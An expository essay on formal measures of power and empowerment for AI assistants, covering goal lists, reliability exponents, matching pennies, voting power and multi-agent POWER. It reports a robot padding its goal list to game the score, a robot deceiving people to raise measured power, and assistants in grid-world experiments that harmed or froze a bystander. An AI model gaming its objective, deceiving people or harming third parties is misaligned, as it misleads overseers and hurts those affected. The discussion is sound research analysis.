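Broad goals distort comparisons too. If we add "get a hot drink" to a list of tea and coffee, the agent's power at ζ = 2 rises from 1 bit to 1.58 in room 1 and from −1 bit to 0.58 in room 3. The difference between having a choice and having none shrinks from 2 bits to 1. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge in an appendix that some goals come in many more variations than others and that some are much broader.

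### Many faint chances

A long enough list of unlikely goals can outweigh a shorter list of certain ones. At a fair with 10,000 raffles, each with 100 different and equally likely prizes, a visitor with one ticket can enter any raffle, so her capability for each of the million prizes is 0.01. At ζ = 2, each prize contributes 0.0001, which makes 100 effective goals, or about 6.64 bits. A shopper who can take home any one of 64 items for certain has only 6 bits.

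Empowerment favours the fair even more strongly, with 13.3 bits against the shop's 6, because the prize reveals which of the 10,000 raffles the visitor entered. POWER with independent uniform rewards favours the shop, by about 0.98 to 0.61, because the average value of 100 random prizes is rarely far from 0.5, and so even the best raffle is only a little better than the rest.

Raising the exponent ζ above about 2.1 gives the shop the higher score, and at ζ = 3 the fair scores 0 bits. But a fair with more than 64 million prizes at the same odds would outscore the shop at ζ = 3, and a large enough fair would do so at any exponent. This is unavoidable under the axioms, which require that an unreachable goal contribute nothing, that any increase in capability count, and that all goals count equally. A million goals with the same small chance of success therefore contribute a million times as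 much as one.

We could ignore goals with a capability below, say, 5 per cent, but then the score wouldn't rise when a capability increased from 1 to 4 per cent, which violates I2. Averaging over one list of goals for both places wouldn't help, because the average would rank them the same way as the sum. Whether the fair offers less power is debatable. The visitor has far more tickets to choose from than the shopper has items, but whatever she wants, she has only a 1 per cent chance of getting it.

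### Worthless options

Amartya Sen objected to counting the options on a menu because some are worth less to a person than others. His objection applies equally to counting goals. Suppose room 1 gets a third button that dispenses dishwater. If dishwater is on the list of goals, the occupant's power rises from 1 bit to 1.58, just as it would with a button for soup. This happens because neutrality prevents the score from depending on which goals a person can attain.

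Heitzig and Potham avoid judging which capabilities matter. They point out that an approach based on people's freedoms needs a list of fundamental capabilities, which is hard to compile. The dishwater button problem arises because they do without such a list. There are two ways to avoid or reduce the problem, each with a drawback.

One option is to give each goal a weight w and add up w · C^ζ. If dishwater has a weight of 0, the third button adds nothing. The measure stays additive if the weight of a combined goal is the product of the separate weights. Weights can also correct for some splits. If each colour of cup has a weight of 0.5, an occupant who can choose her cup scores 1 bit again. But if the machine picks the cup, the same weights reduce her score to 0.32 bits at ζ = 2. A weight of 2 for each cup would keep her score at 1 bit, but would give her 2.32 bits if she could choose. No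 fixed weight works in both cases, and someone still has to decide what each goal is worth.

The weights could instead come from a prior, a probability distribution over the goals the person might have. The dishwater goal would have a probability close to zero. Heitzig and Potham suggest replacing the sum with an expected value under a prior that the system updates as it learns about the person. This would be a compromise with assistance games, in which a machine starts out uncertain about what a person wants and learns it by interacting with her.

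But probabilities must add up to 1, so this turns the count into a weighted average and gives up I4. If A and B are equally likely, room 1 scores log₂ 1 = 0 bits. Adding C as a third equally likely goal lowers the score to −0.58 bits. As the system learns what the occupant wants, the other options count for less. Once it is certain that she wants tea, room 1 and the tea machine both score 0 bits, so removing her coffee button doesn't lower the score. Heitzig and Potham see the speed of learning and unlearning as a way to choose a point between only empowering people and only assisting them.

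### Reading goals off the states

In the same appendix, Heitzig and Potham consider doing without a separate list by making every state a goal. The rule is simplest when the states form a tree, so that no two paths lead to the same state. They assume that a person heading for a distant state aims at each state along the way in turn. If p(s, s′) is the probability that she reaches s′ next when she aims for it, the effective number of goals X(s) is

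X(s) = 1 + γ^ζ · Σ_s′ p(s, s′)^ζ · X(s′).

The 1 stands for the current state, a goal that already holds, and X is 1 at a final state. Without a discount, X for room 1 is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A program can calculate X by working backwards from the final states, without calculating each capability separately. If several paths can lead to the same state, Heitzig and Potham keep the formula and treat each course of events as a goal, so two routes to Leeds count as two goals.

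This rule removes the modeller's freedom to choose goals, but it still counts dishwater as much as tea. The score also depends on how finely the model divides the world. Heitzig and Potham warned in 2025 that using single states as goals would cause problems when someone refines the model, because refining it splits states, just as distinguishing between cups splits the goal of tea.

Dividing time more finely has a similar effect. With γ = 0.9 and ζ = 2, someone who walks down a corridor in ten steps, with no choice at any point, scores about 2.25 bits, while someone who can have any one of four drinks at the next step scores 2.08 bits. If the modeller divides each of the walker's steps in two and adjusts γ so that the whole walk carries the same discount, the walker's score rises to about 3.15 bits.

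### Choosing the list to raise the score

A system whose objective is to increase someone's power also has a reason to influence how the measure counts that person's goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that the choice of goals and the level of detail could lead to "convenient" but inaccurate models, and so to wishful thinking. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues state that a robot maximising a capability objective can game the choice of its goal family. They leave discussion of this failure and a proposed fix to a companion manuscript.

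A robot that can edit the list of goals could game the formula by padding the list. Suppose the person it serves can get only tea. Offering her tea in ten colours of cup and listing each colour as a goal would give her 3.32 bits, while installing a coffee machine would give her 1 bit. The robot would gain nothing by deleting goals, because deleting an unreachable goal leaves the score unchanged and deleting an attainable one lowers it. If the score were instead the share of listed goals she can attain, the robot could maximise it by deleting all the unreachable ones. I4 therefore removes the incentive to shorten the list but not the incentive to pad it.

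Fixing the list in advance prevents such editing, but the list may still be uneven. Suppose it has 50 entries for drinks and one for medical care, and the only goal on it that a person can attain is her current state. Access to a bar serving all 50 drinks would raise her power from 0 to 5.67 bits, while access to a clinic would raise it to 1 bit. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the possible goals from large language models, whose training requires statistical data about what people in general want. This would avoid the need for data about each individual's goals, but the list could still divide drinks more finely than medicine because people write about them that way.

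A list can also leave out goals that matter, and losing the ability to attain an unlisted goal doesn't affect the score. Experiments with attainable utility preservation suggest that this may be less serious than it sounds, since random reward functions were enough to discourage damage. One reason is that many goals depend on the same conditions. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) gives the example of paint spilled on a factory floor, which interferes with the many objectives that require a clean floor. A list that omits the designers' real goal may therefore still contain others that the spill affects. But these experiments test whether a penalty discourages damage. They don't show that a random list can be used to compare two people's power, and splitting and padding do the most harm in that comparison.

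## What the measure assumes about skill and about other agents

An agent's chance of attaining a goal depends on how skilfully it would pursue the goal and on what other agents would do in the meantime. Measures of power make different assumptions about both, so two measures that use the same list of goals can still give the same agent different scores.

### Ideal and predicted behaviour

Suppose a woman has one attempt at opening her uncle's safe, which has a four-digit code she has never seen. She can enter any of the 10,000 possible codes. The best policy enters the right one, so an ideal agent in her place would open the safe with probability 1. Realistically, she will guess and succeed with probability 0.0001.

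In one sense she could open the safe, because nothing stops her from pressing the right keys. But she can't open it knowingly, since she can't decide to open it and expect to succeed.

POWER and empowerment score what she could do, because both take a maximum over the ways she might act. Her empowerment is one bit, as in room 1, because the right code opens the safe and any other leaves it shut. Capability instead scores the behaviour a model predicts. If the two goals are "open" and "shut", her individual power is almost 0 bits, because she can only rely on leaving the safe shut.

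Heitzig and Potham prove that, in a one-step situation where each outcome is a goal, a fully rational person's individual power with ζ = 1 is at least as high as her empowerment. In room 2, for example, her power is 0.58 bits and her empowerment is 0.19 bits. They point out that the inequality can fail for a person who is not fully rational. It can also fail for a person who lacks information, as in the example of the safe.

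When capability depends on predicted behaviour, a goal counts as unreachable if the person would never find her way to it, even if a path exists. For example, a back door in her house adds nothing to her measured capability if she doesn't know about it.

Assuming ideal behaviour lets the measure do without a theory of psychology. The score depends only on the game form, so it describes the situation and is the same for anyone in it. It is also a sensible upper limit for an agent whose skill is unknown, and it separates ignorance from physical obstacles. If a man stays in an unlocked room because he believes the door is locked, the ideal score still counts leaving as a goal he can attain, which shows that he needs information rather than a key.

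The case for using predicted behaviour is that it reflects people's actual chances of success. If a measure assumes perfect knowledge, informing someone can't raise their score. Suppose a robot will unlock the left of two gates, and a visitor must choose a path before she can see which gate is open. If she has no idea what the robot will do, she gets through half the time. If she knows that the robot has committed to the left gate, she always gets through. Her capability doubles, but the ideal score is 1 in both cases because the best policy is always to go left.

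Heitzig and Potham generalise this example. They consider a robot that fully maximises their measure and can commit to any policy, and a single, perfectly rational person who may be wrong about what the robot will do. If her goals don't depend on whether the robot commits, one of the robot's best options is to commit to the policy it would have followed anyway. This gives her no new options, but she can plan better because she knows what the robot will do.

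The drawback is that the score is only as accurate as the prediction. Heitzig and Potham warn in particular against wishful thinking about human behaviour. A robot that overestimates people's skill would give them tools they can't use and count this as an increase in their power.

A modeller can also combine the two approaches by limiting what the ideal agent knows. If the agent must use the same policy whatever the code is, even the best policy opens the safe only once in 10,000 attempts. This accounts for ignorance but not for slips and confusion, which matter in Heitzig and Potham's next two results.

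### How long a menu should be

Suppose a person chooses from a menu of k options, each of which attains a different goal. She knows what she wants but sometimes picks the wrong option. Heitzig and Potham assume she is Boltzmann-rational, meaning she picks each option with a probability proportional to e^(β × value), where β measures her rationality. The option she wants has a value of 1 and the others have a value of 0. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at β = 3 she is about 20 times as likely to pick the right option as any particular wrong one.

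Her capability for each goal is therefore e^β / (e^β + k − 1), and her power, leaving out the discount, is

I = log₂ k + ζ · log₂ [e^β / (e^β + k − 1)].

The first term rises as the menu gets longer, and the second falls because there are more ways to go wrong. Setting the derivative to zero gives 1/k = ζ/(e^β + k − 1), so power peaks at

k = (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1).

With β = 3 and ζ = 2, the best menu has about 19 options.

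| Options | Chance of getting the one she wants | Power, ζ = 1 | Power, ζ = 2 | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.93 bits | 0.86 bits | 1 bit |
| 5 | 0.83 | 2.06 bits | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 0.53 | 3.32 bits | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 0.17 | 4.08 bits | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 4.30 bits | −1.36 bits | 9.97 bits |

At ζ = 2, a menu of 100 options gives her less power than a menu of five, but a robot that maximised her empowerment would keep adding options.

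At ζ = 1 power has no peak. The effective number of goals keeps rising towards e^β, or about 20, so power approaches 4.33 bits. The best length would be about 190 options with ζ = 1.1 and only nine or ten with ζ = 3, so it depends on the reliability exponent as much as on the person.

It also depends on the kind of mistake. In a Boltzmann model, every new option adds another chance of error. Suppose instead that she picks at random one time in ten, however long the menu is, and otherwise gets what she wants. Her capability then never falls below 0.9, and her power rises with every added option for any exponent up to 10. Which model is better is an empirical question about how people choose from menus, which is outside the scope of the proof.

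Because the measure uses predicted behaviour, the layout of a menu affects a person's power, which seems right. If the 100 options are grouped into ten categories of ten, a person with β = 3 first picks a category and then an item. Once in the right category, she picks the right item with probability 0.69. If she values that category at 0.69 and the others at 0, she picks it with probability 0.47, so she gets what she wants about 32 per cent of the time, up from 17 per cent without the categories. At ζ = 2, the categories raise her power from 1.51 to 3.39 bits, but they would not raise an ideal agent's power.

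### When to ask for confirmation

Mistakes also give a robot a reason to check its orders. In Heitzig and Potham's example, a person wants the robot to do either A or B, and each of her responses is wrong with probability ε. The robot decides in advance to act after k consistent responses, meaning one order and k − 1 confirmations. If she fails to confirm at any point, they start again. Each response takes one step, and the discount factor γ penalizes delay.

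In each round, she gives k correct responses with probability p = (1 − ε)ᵏ and k wrong ones with probability εᵏ, in which case the robot does the wrong thing. With the remaining probability, q = 1 − p − εᵏ, the round starts over. Adding up the chances of success in the first round, the second and so on gives

C = γᵏp / (1 − γᵏq).

With 10 per cent errors and γ = 0.99, the capability is:

- 0.891 if the robot obeys at once,
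- 0.964 if it asks once,
- 0.958 if it asks twice.

Asking once is best. A second question would prevent almost all the remaining errors, but the harm from the extra delay would outweigh that benefit. With γ = 0.9, the robot should obey immediately.

The best number of questions for the robot to ask first rises and then falls as people become more error-prone. At γ = 0.99, the robot should ask no questions if the error rate is 1 per cent, one if it is 10 per cent and two if it is 30 per cent. At 49 per cent it should again ask none and obey at once, because the person's confirmations are barely more reliable than chance and mostly cause delay.

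For an ideal person who never makes mistakes, C is γᵏ, so every question lowers it. Heitzig and Potham note that a robot maximising a discounted version of empowerment would therefore obey immediately. Their result assumes that errors are independent, but someone who has misunderstood the difference between A and B will confirm the wrong order every time, so asking again won't help.

### Three opponents in matching pennies

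Other people's behaviour affects an agent's score even when the agent's skill is perfect. In matching pennies, Alice and Bob each show one side of a coin, and the coins either match or differ. Suppose Alice might want either outcome and always plays as well as possible. The table gives her undiscounted scores under three assumptions about Bob. The POWER scores assume independent uniform rewards.

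| Bob's move | Alice's capability for "match" and "differ" | Individual power, ζ = 2 | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| She knows he will show heads | 1, 1 | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| He tosses his coin | 0.5, 0.5 | −1 bit | 0.5 |
| He moves second and thwarts her | 0, 0 | minus infinity | 0.33 |

Alice has the same coin and the same two moves in each case, but her power depends on how Bob behaves. If Bob is predictable, she has the same power as someone in room 1. If he acts randomly, she has the same power as someone in room 3. If he sees her coin and knows what she wants, he can defeat either goal.

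In the last case, Bob is hostile and can see Alice's coin. If he is hostile but has to move without seeing it, she can toss the coin and get whichever outcome she wants half the time. If he moves second but always wants the coins to differ, Alice can't get them to match but is certain that they will differ, so for her he works like the tea machine.

Heitzig and Potham average over the goals that other people might have. If Bob is equally likely to want either result and his play is symmetric, this averaging makes his choice look like a coin toss. Social norms can therefore increase power by making other people predictable. For example, a driver can plan a journey because nearly everyone keeps to the same side of the road.

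Heitzig and Potham also conclude that a robot could raise people's power by deceiving them when accurate beliefs about each other would lead them into a bad outcome. For example, it could convince each member of a group that the others will cooperate. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the robot for any gap between what people believe about each other and what the robot's model predicts.

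### What a player can force

We can avoid predicting other people by counting only what a player can secure whatever the others do. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions, describe this with an effectivity function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasoning About Power in Games* (2017) explains that the function E assigns to every group of players C a collection of sets of outcomes. A set X belongs to E(C) if the group can ensure that the outcome lies in X. Any group that can force X can also force every set containing X.

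*Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic* (Pauly, 1999) applied the idea to situations with many steps by attaching to each state a game whose result is the next state. An agent that can guarantee an outcome in X is called alpha-effective for X. Alice is not alpha-effective for a match, because no single move of hers guarantees one. She is beta-effective for it, because for each move Bob might make, she has a reply that produces a match. The difference is whether she has to move before she knows what he will do.

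If we represent a goal by a set of outcomes and leave out chance and delay, an effectivity function lists the goals for which a player's worst-case capability is 1. We could then measure worst-case power by counting these goals. But if one player can force a result, no other player can force an incompatible one. If Alice can force either of two outcomes, Bob can't force any single outcome, because Alice could always force a different one.

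This makes the worst case a poor guide to power in committees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the original six members of the European Economic Community as an example. France, Germany and Italy had four votes each in its Council, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A proposal from the Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. No country could pass or block a proposal by itself, so France has no more power than Luxembourg in the worst case. Yet France and Germany together could block any proposal, and with Italy they could pass any proposal.

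France and Luxembourg get different scores once we predict how the other countries will vote. If each of the others votes yes or no at random, a proposal that France wants and votes for passes with probability 0.375, and one that it opposes and votes against fails with probability 0.9375. With ζ = 1, France's power is log₂(0.375 + 0.9375), or about 0.39 bits. Luxembourg's power is 0 bits, because the other countries' votes always add up to an even number, so its single vote can never turn a losing side into a winning one. This difference is real, but the random model also assumes that France and Germany vote independently, which allies may not do.

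Effectivity functions have the advantage of covering groups as well as individuals. Heitzig and Potham mention that one could define collective power similarly, from a group's capability for collective goals, and use it in the total for a population. Their main formula, however, adds up only the power of individuals.

### POWER in games with several players

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, a 2021 project that Turner supervised, uses the strategies that the other players are following. The setting is a Bayesian game. Each player first receives a private type, which determines how they value the outcomes, from a distribution that everyone knows. The players then choose their actions simultaneously. If σ₋ᵢ stands for the strategies of everyone except player i, that player's POWER is

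POWERᵢ = E_t [ max_a Uᵢ(t, a, σ₋ᵢ) ],

where t is the player's type, a is an action, and Uᵢ is the expected reward given the other players' likely types and actions. In words, it is the average over your possible goals of the best you could do if the others kept to their strategies.

In a comment on the post, Turner says he first considered a definition that assumes everyone else does their worst against whatever goal you have. He decided this wasn't quite right because POWER in a single-agent problem depends on the current state, and he came to see the other players' strategies as the equivalent of that state. The worst-case definition would give the same score to a person among friends and a person among enemies if both had the same options.

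The main result concerns constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number c. Stavrianos proves that the players' POWER then adds up to at least c, and to exactly c only when they are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody could do better by changing strategy alone. POWER measures what a player could get, so each player's POWER is at least as high as their actual expected reward, and these expected rewards add up to c. The two are equal for every player only if everyone is already playing a best response.

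For example, suppose Alice gets 1 if the coins match and Bob gets 1 if they differ. If both toss their coins, neither can average more than 0.5, so each has a POWER of 0.5 and the total is 1. If both always show heads, Alice wins every time, but Bob could win every time by switching to tails, so each has a POWER of 1 and the total is 2. Bob's mistake raises Alice's POWER without lowering his own.

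Stavrianos uses the term power-scarcity for the general idea that as players get better, they stop leaving openings for others, and one player's gain in POWER increasingly comes at another's expense. The commenter adamShimi objected that this is obvious, since playing a constant-sum game well leaves the other players fewer openings. Turner replied that he had at first expected the players' total POWER to be constant for all strategies, not just in equilibrium.

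At the opposite extreme, all players have the same rewards. Stavrianos suspects that the players' total POWER then equals what it would be if everyone else did exactly what each player wanted, but that can't be true of every equilibrium. If two friends want to eat together but must choose a restaurant separately, and each expects the other to pick the worse one, neither gains by switching alone. Both then have less POWER than they would with a perfectly cooperative partner. *Game-theoretic Alignment in terms of Attainable Utility*, a follow-up post, treats games with opposed and identical rewards as limiting cases of a broader relationship between how well players' interests agree and how scarce POWER is.

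The definition holds the other agents' strategies fixed, so it leaves out an agent's power to change them. Turner's example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly tears off the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. The definition measures how well each driver could respond to the other's strategy, but not the advantage of committing first.

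### Power over one other agent

Some measures describe one agent's power over another. De Luca (2023), in *Power Relations in Game Theory*, defines this power as the weight that one player gives to another's interests when choosing. This definition thus measures what the other measures assume about people's behaviour. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player who gives the other's interests the same weight as his own cooperates, while the other still defects.

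Li and Dennis (2023), in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning*, start instead from the damage one agent could do. They define agent j's power over agent i as

Uᵢ(everyone follows their policy) − min_a Uᵢ(j takes action a for one step),

where Uᵢ is i's expected total reward and everyone returns to their policy after the deviation. If all of j's actions cost i the same ten points, the difference is 0. The harm is unavoidable, so Li and Dennis don't count it as power.

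Li and Dennis are concerned with teams in which a single failure can make the whole team fail. An assembly line may produce more than workers who each make the whole product, but any one worker can stop it. In their Attack-Defense game, a player who picks X earns 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 if the partner attacks, while Y earns 2 in either case. If the player subtracts λ times the partner's power from the reward, X is worth 3 − 3λ and Y is worth 2, so Y is better once λ exceeds 1/3. They apply this penalty in every state, including those that only a deviation could lead to. Without the penalty in those states, an agent whose partner had just failed would have no further reason to be careful and would trust the partner more than before. In a simulated cooking game, agents trained with the penalty had less power over each other than agents trained on the task alone.

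The measure suits this purpose better than it suits power in general. It counts only the ability to make things worse, so being able to double your income adds nothing to the score of a benefactor who has decided not to. It also compares the worst case with what the other agent is already doing, so an enemy who is doing as much harm as possible scores 0 and would score higher by doing less.

### Helping one person at another's expense

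*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an assistant that serves one person reduces the influence of someone else nearby. In its simulations, a user, a bystander and an assistant share a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander head for goal cells, and whenever one of them arrives, a new goal appears elsewhere. The assistant learns by trial and error. It is rewarded either for raising the user's empowerment or for helping the user reach a goal it infers from the user's behaviour. Neither objective includes the bystander.

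Yang and colleagues measure "effective empowerment", the mutual information between an agent's next three actions and the state that follows. They calculate it from the agents' assumed behaviour, whereas channel capacity uses the distribution of actions that maximises the mutual information. They count the assistant as disempowering the bystander if the bystander's total effective empowerment over an episode is lower than it would be with an assistant that acts at random. The table gives the share of randomly generated layouts in which this happened, with 100 layouts per row.

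| What the assistant can do | Trained to raise the user's empowerment | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Also freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differ significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference and freezes the bystander to stop them. The other assistant assumes the bystander moves at random when it calculates the user's empowerment, so it has already allowed for those movements and has less reason to prevent them.

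The harm took different forms. One assistant pushed boxes towards the bystander's goal, couldn't pull them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode. In another layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the boxes where they were because freeing the bystander would not have helped the user.

The 96 per cent is strong evidence that a helpful objective can harm a third party in this environment. The middling rates are harder to interpret because the definition counts any fall, however small, so an assistant with no systematic effect could produce a fall in about half the layouts by chance. The rates of 27 and 31 per cent mean that the bystander usually did no worse than with a random assistant. A random assistant is a questionable baseline, since it also pushes boxes into people's way. Experiments on small grids with simple agents that don't adapt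 can show that the effect is possible, but not how common it would be among people.

The experiment also depends on predicting what other agents will do. On a worst-case measure, a bystander whom the assistant can freeze at any time gets the same low score however the assistant was trained, because the score depends on what the assistant could do. Only a measure that uses the assistant's actual policy can distinguish the 27 per cent result from the 96 per cent result.

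In a further trial, Yang and colleagues trained the assistant on the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They looked at the 106 of 110 layouts in which an assistant trained only on the user's empowerment had disempowered the bystander. The joint objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached significantly fewer goals. They see no objective way to decide whose empowerment should count for more.

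## Whether attaining goals is the same as having control

A measure based on predicted behaviour counts whatever other people let happen towards a person's power. If everyone around her wants what she wants, she will attain most of her goals, though she may have had no part in bringing them about. Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness separates this case from one in which she brings the outcome about, but the distinction is hard to capture with measures of attainment.

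### Luck and decisiveness

In 1980, Barry asked in the title of a two-part article whether it is better to be powerful or lucky. By his definitions, a person's chance of success is the sum of her luck, which is the chance she would have without trying, and her decisiveness, which is how much trying adds to that chance. We can apply these definitions to the rooms by treating a random button press as not trying.

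| Situation | Drink wanted | Luck | Decisiveness | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | tea | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Room 2 | tea | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Room 3 | tea | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Tea machine | tea | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tea machine | coffee | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows capability. It is 1 for both a tea drinker in room 1 and a tea drinker at the tea machine, although only the one in room 1 affects the drink.

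Braham uses the same quantity but calls it freedom. A person's freedom to do something is the probability that she does it, given that she tries. In his example, a member of a society of four needs the consent of at least two of the others. If each consents with probability 0.5, her freedom is 0.5. Braham identifies this with what voting theorists call success, which means getting the outcome you choose, whether or not you could force it. He keeps the word "power" for the ability to change the result by changing sides. On his definitions, capability measures freedom, and a person can have a lot of freedom without having power.

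An agent can attain its goals without controlling the outcome. In the original European Economic Community, Luxembourg's vote could never change the result. If the other five countries vote at random, a proposal that Luxembourg supports passes with probability 0.22 and one that it opposes fails with probability 0.78. If Luxembourg is equally likely to support or oppose a proposal, it therefore gets the outcome it wants half the time.

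Braham counts only cases in which the person makes an attempt. Otherwise, someone dragged to Downing Street and forced to hold a placard would count as enjoying freedom of expression. But this requirement doesn't remove luck from the measure. As he acknowledges, a man can try to leave a room while somebody drags him out. Nobody has prevented his attempt, so it counts as a success, although he would have left even if he hadn't tried.

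Subtracting luck from success would deal with that case but would create a problem with groups. Suppose all three of the others refuse consent. If any one of them changed her mind, there would still be only one consent, which is too few, so none of them is decisive alone. Yet together they have stopped the fourth person. Braham concludes that coalitions do the preventing, and that definitions based on single individuals fail.

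Success can also depend on another person's goodwill. A slave whose master permits everything succeeds at whatever he tries, so his capability for each goal is 1 if the model predicts that the master will stay kind. The philosopher Philip Pettit denies that such a person is free, because the master could stop him at any time. In Pettit's view, a free person doesn't need "luck, cunning, or fawning" to avoid interference. Braham replies that his framework can express this stricter idea by requiring that no coalition could prevent the action. Under that requirement, a person has power only over what he can force, so most people in a committee are powerless.

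### Inevitable goals

Luck affects individual power most when goals overlap, as they did for the prisoner in York. An unconscious hospital patient in Leeds might already satisfy eight listed goals, such as being in Yorkshire, indoors and in bed, and be unable to attain any others. Her power would then be log₂ 8 = 3 bits, whatever the reliability exponent, which is the same as that of a diner who can order any one of eight dishes.

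If someone has no influence, her capability for a goal is the probability that it comes about anyway, apart from any discount. With ζ = 1, these probabilities add up to the expected number of listed goals that her future will satisfy. Her score is the logarithm of that number, so it measures how many of the listed goals fit her circumstances.

Counting inevitable goals can distort choices even in a system that only compares its own options. Such goals add the same amount to a person's sum under every option, but Heitzig and Potham's total for a population gives more weight to people with less power. Suppose a robot can give one extra attainable goal either to the patient, once she wakes, or to a man with only one inevitable goal. Her effective number of goals would rise from 8 to 9, and his from 1 to 2. With the inequality parameter ξ set to 1, the total is based on the sum of the reciprocals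 of these numbers. Helping the patient reduces that sum by 1/8 − 1/9, or about 0.014, and helping the man reduces it by 0.5. The robot would treat the man's gain as 36 times as valuable, even if the only difference between them is that more of the descriptions on the list fit her.

### Goals that exclude one another

The problem disappears if every possible future satisfies exactly one goal, as Heitzig and Potham recommended in 2025. A person with no influence then has 0 bits of power at ζ = 1 and 0 or less at higher exponents, so a positive score shows that a person has some influence.

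When goals are exclusive and ζ = 1, individual power is also related to Barry's distinction between luck and decisiveness. The luck for all the goals adds up to 1, so the effective number of goals is 1 plus the total decisiveness. This is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2 in room 1, 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 in room 2, and 1 in room 3. However, the preference for reliability rules out ζ = 1. At ζ = 2, the tea machine scores 0 bits and room 3 scores −1 bit, even though neither occupant is decisive.

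Requiring goals to be exclusive has a drawback, because many things people want overlap. Suppose one button gives tea or coffee at random and another gives juice or water at random. If the four drinks are the goals, each has a capability of 0.5, and power at ζ = 2 is log₂(4 × 0.25) = 0 bits, even though the occupant can reliably choose between a hot drink and a cold one. If the only goals are a hot drink and a cold drink, her power is 1 bit, but the list would miss any choice between tea and coffee. An exclusive list can describe the drinks at either level of detail, but not at both.

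Goals reached at different times also overlap, since a traveller might visit both Leeds and London by noon. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues make such goals mutually exclusive by counting only the first one reached. If the only route to London passes through Leeds, the traveller's capability for London is 0, even though she is certain to get there. They describe this rule as a device for analysis and don't claim that people care about the order in which they reach their goals.

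Exclusive goals are also incompatible with coverage, the requirement that every state satisfy some goal. Under coverage, the starting state already satisfies a goal, so every future satisfies that goal. Since no future can satisfy a second one, nobody can attain anything new, and everyone's power is 0.

### Individual power as an upper limit on empowerment

Empowerment, the most information that an agent's actions can transmit to later states, doesn't have this problem with luck, because inevitable outcomes carry no information about the action. By Heitzig and Potham's Proposition 3, a fully rational person's individual power at ζ = 1 is at least as high as her empowerment if she makes a single choice, each outcome is a goal, and none of these goals holds at the start.

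The proof uses a forecast of the outcome that ignores the action. The information that actions transmit can't exceed the average error of any such forecast, where the error for an outcome is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after the action and its forecast probability. Heitzig and Potham set the forecast probability of each outcome to its capability divided by Z, the sum of all the capabilities. No action makes an outcome more likely than its capability, so the ratio never exceeds Z and the error never exceeds log₂ Z, which is individual power.

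In room 2, Z is 1.5 and the forecast is 0.5 for each drink. The intended drink has probability 0.75, which is 1.5 times the forecast, and the logarithm of that ratio is 0.58. The wrong drink has probability 0.25, which is half the forecast, and the logarithm of that ratio is −1. Empowerment is the average of the two logarithms weighted by probability, 0.75 × 0.58 − 0.25 × 1, or about 0.19 bits. Individual power is the first logarithm alone, 0.58. Empowerment is lower because it counts the failures as noise, while individual power adds up only the chances of success.

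For higher exponents, Heitzig and Potham prove that individual power is at least as high as a version of empowerment that penalises noise:

𝔈^ζ = max [ I(A; S′) − (ζ − 1) · H(S′ | A) ],

where H(S′ | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the action is known, and the maximum runs over all ways of distributing probability among the actions. At ζ = 2, both quantities are 1 bit in room 1 and −1 bit in room 3. In room 2, the penalised empowerment is 0.19 − 0.81 = −0.62 bits, compared with an individual power of 0.17 bits.

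Heitzig and Potham conjecture that similar inequalities hold over several steps for a suitable choice of goals. The choice matters because empowerment can be far higher than individual power when some outcomes are not goals.

### From attainment to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect the two measures over any fixed number of steps through a third quantity, goal revelation. Suppose an observer knows the list of N goals but not which one a person is pursuing, and considers each equally likely. Her uncertainty is then log₂ N bits. Goal revelation is the average amount by which watching the whole sequence of states reduces her uncertainty. If the four drinks on a menu are equally likely goals and the person's drink always identifies the goal, revelation is 2 bits. If the person acts the same way whatever the goal, it is 0.

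Their main theorem puts four quantities in order:

floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment.

Realised influence is the directed information from the person's actual actions to the states, averaged over the goals she might have. It can't exceed empowerment, because empowerment is the maximum directed information over every way she could act, including the way she actually does.

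Goal revelation can't exceed realised influence, because a person's goal can affect the world only through her actions. The difference between the two is the influence that her goal doesn't explain. For example, if an occupant of room 1 chooses her button by tossing a coin, regardless of her goal, her realised influence is 1 bit but her goal revelation is 0.

This step needs directed information because people react to what they see. Suppose a woman hopes for either rain or sun, and cheers if the weather matches her hope. We learn nothing about her hope from the weather alone, but we can work it out if we also know whether she cheered. The usual rule that information can only shrink as it passes from goal to action to outcome doesn't hold when actions also depend on outcomes. Massey's result for channels with feedback covers this case.

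The floor comes from an observer who guesses that the person was pursuing whichever goal she attains. Because the goals are exclusive, she never attains more than one. As with the drinks in room 1, this observer is right at least as often as the share of listed goals that the person can attain, which is 2^I / N, where I is individual power.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns the error rate of a guess into a limit on the remaining uncertainty. The observer may not know whether her guess was right and, if it was wrong, which of the other N − 1 goals was the true one. With e = 1 − 2^I / N as the highest possible error rate, the floor is

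B = log₂ N − h(e) − e · log₂(N − 1),

where h(e) is the uncertainty in bits about an event of probability e. If e is higher than the error rate of random guessing, (N − 1)/N, B is 0.

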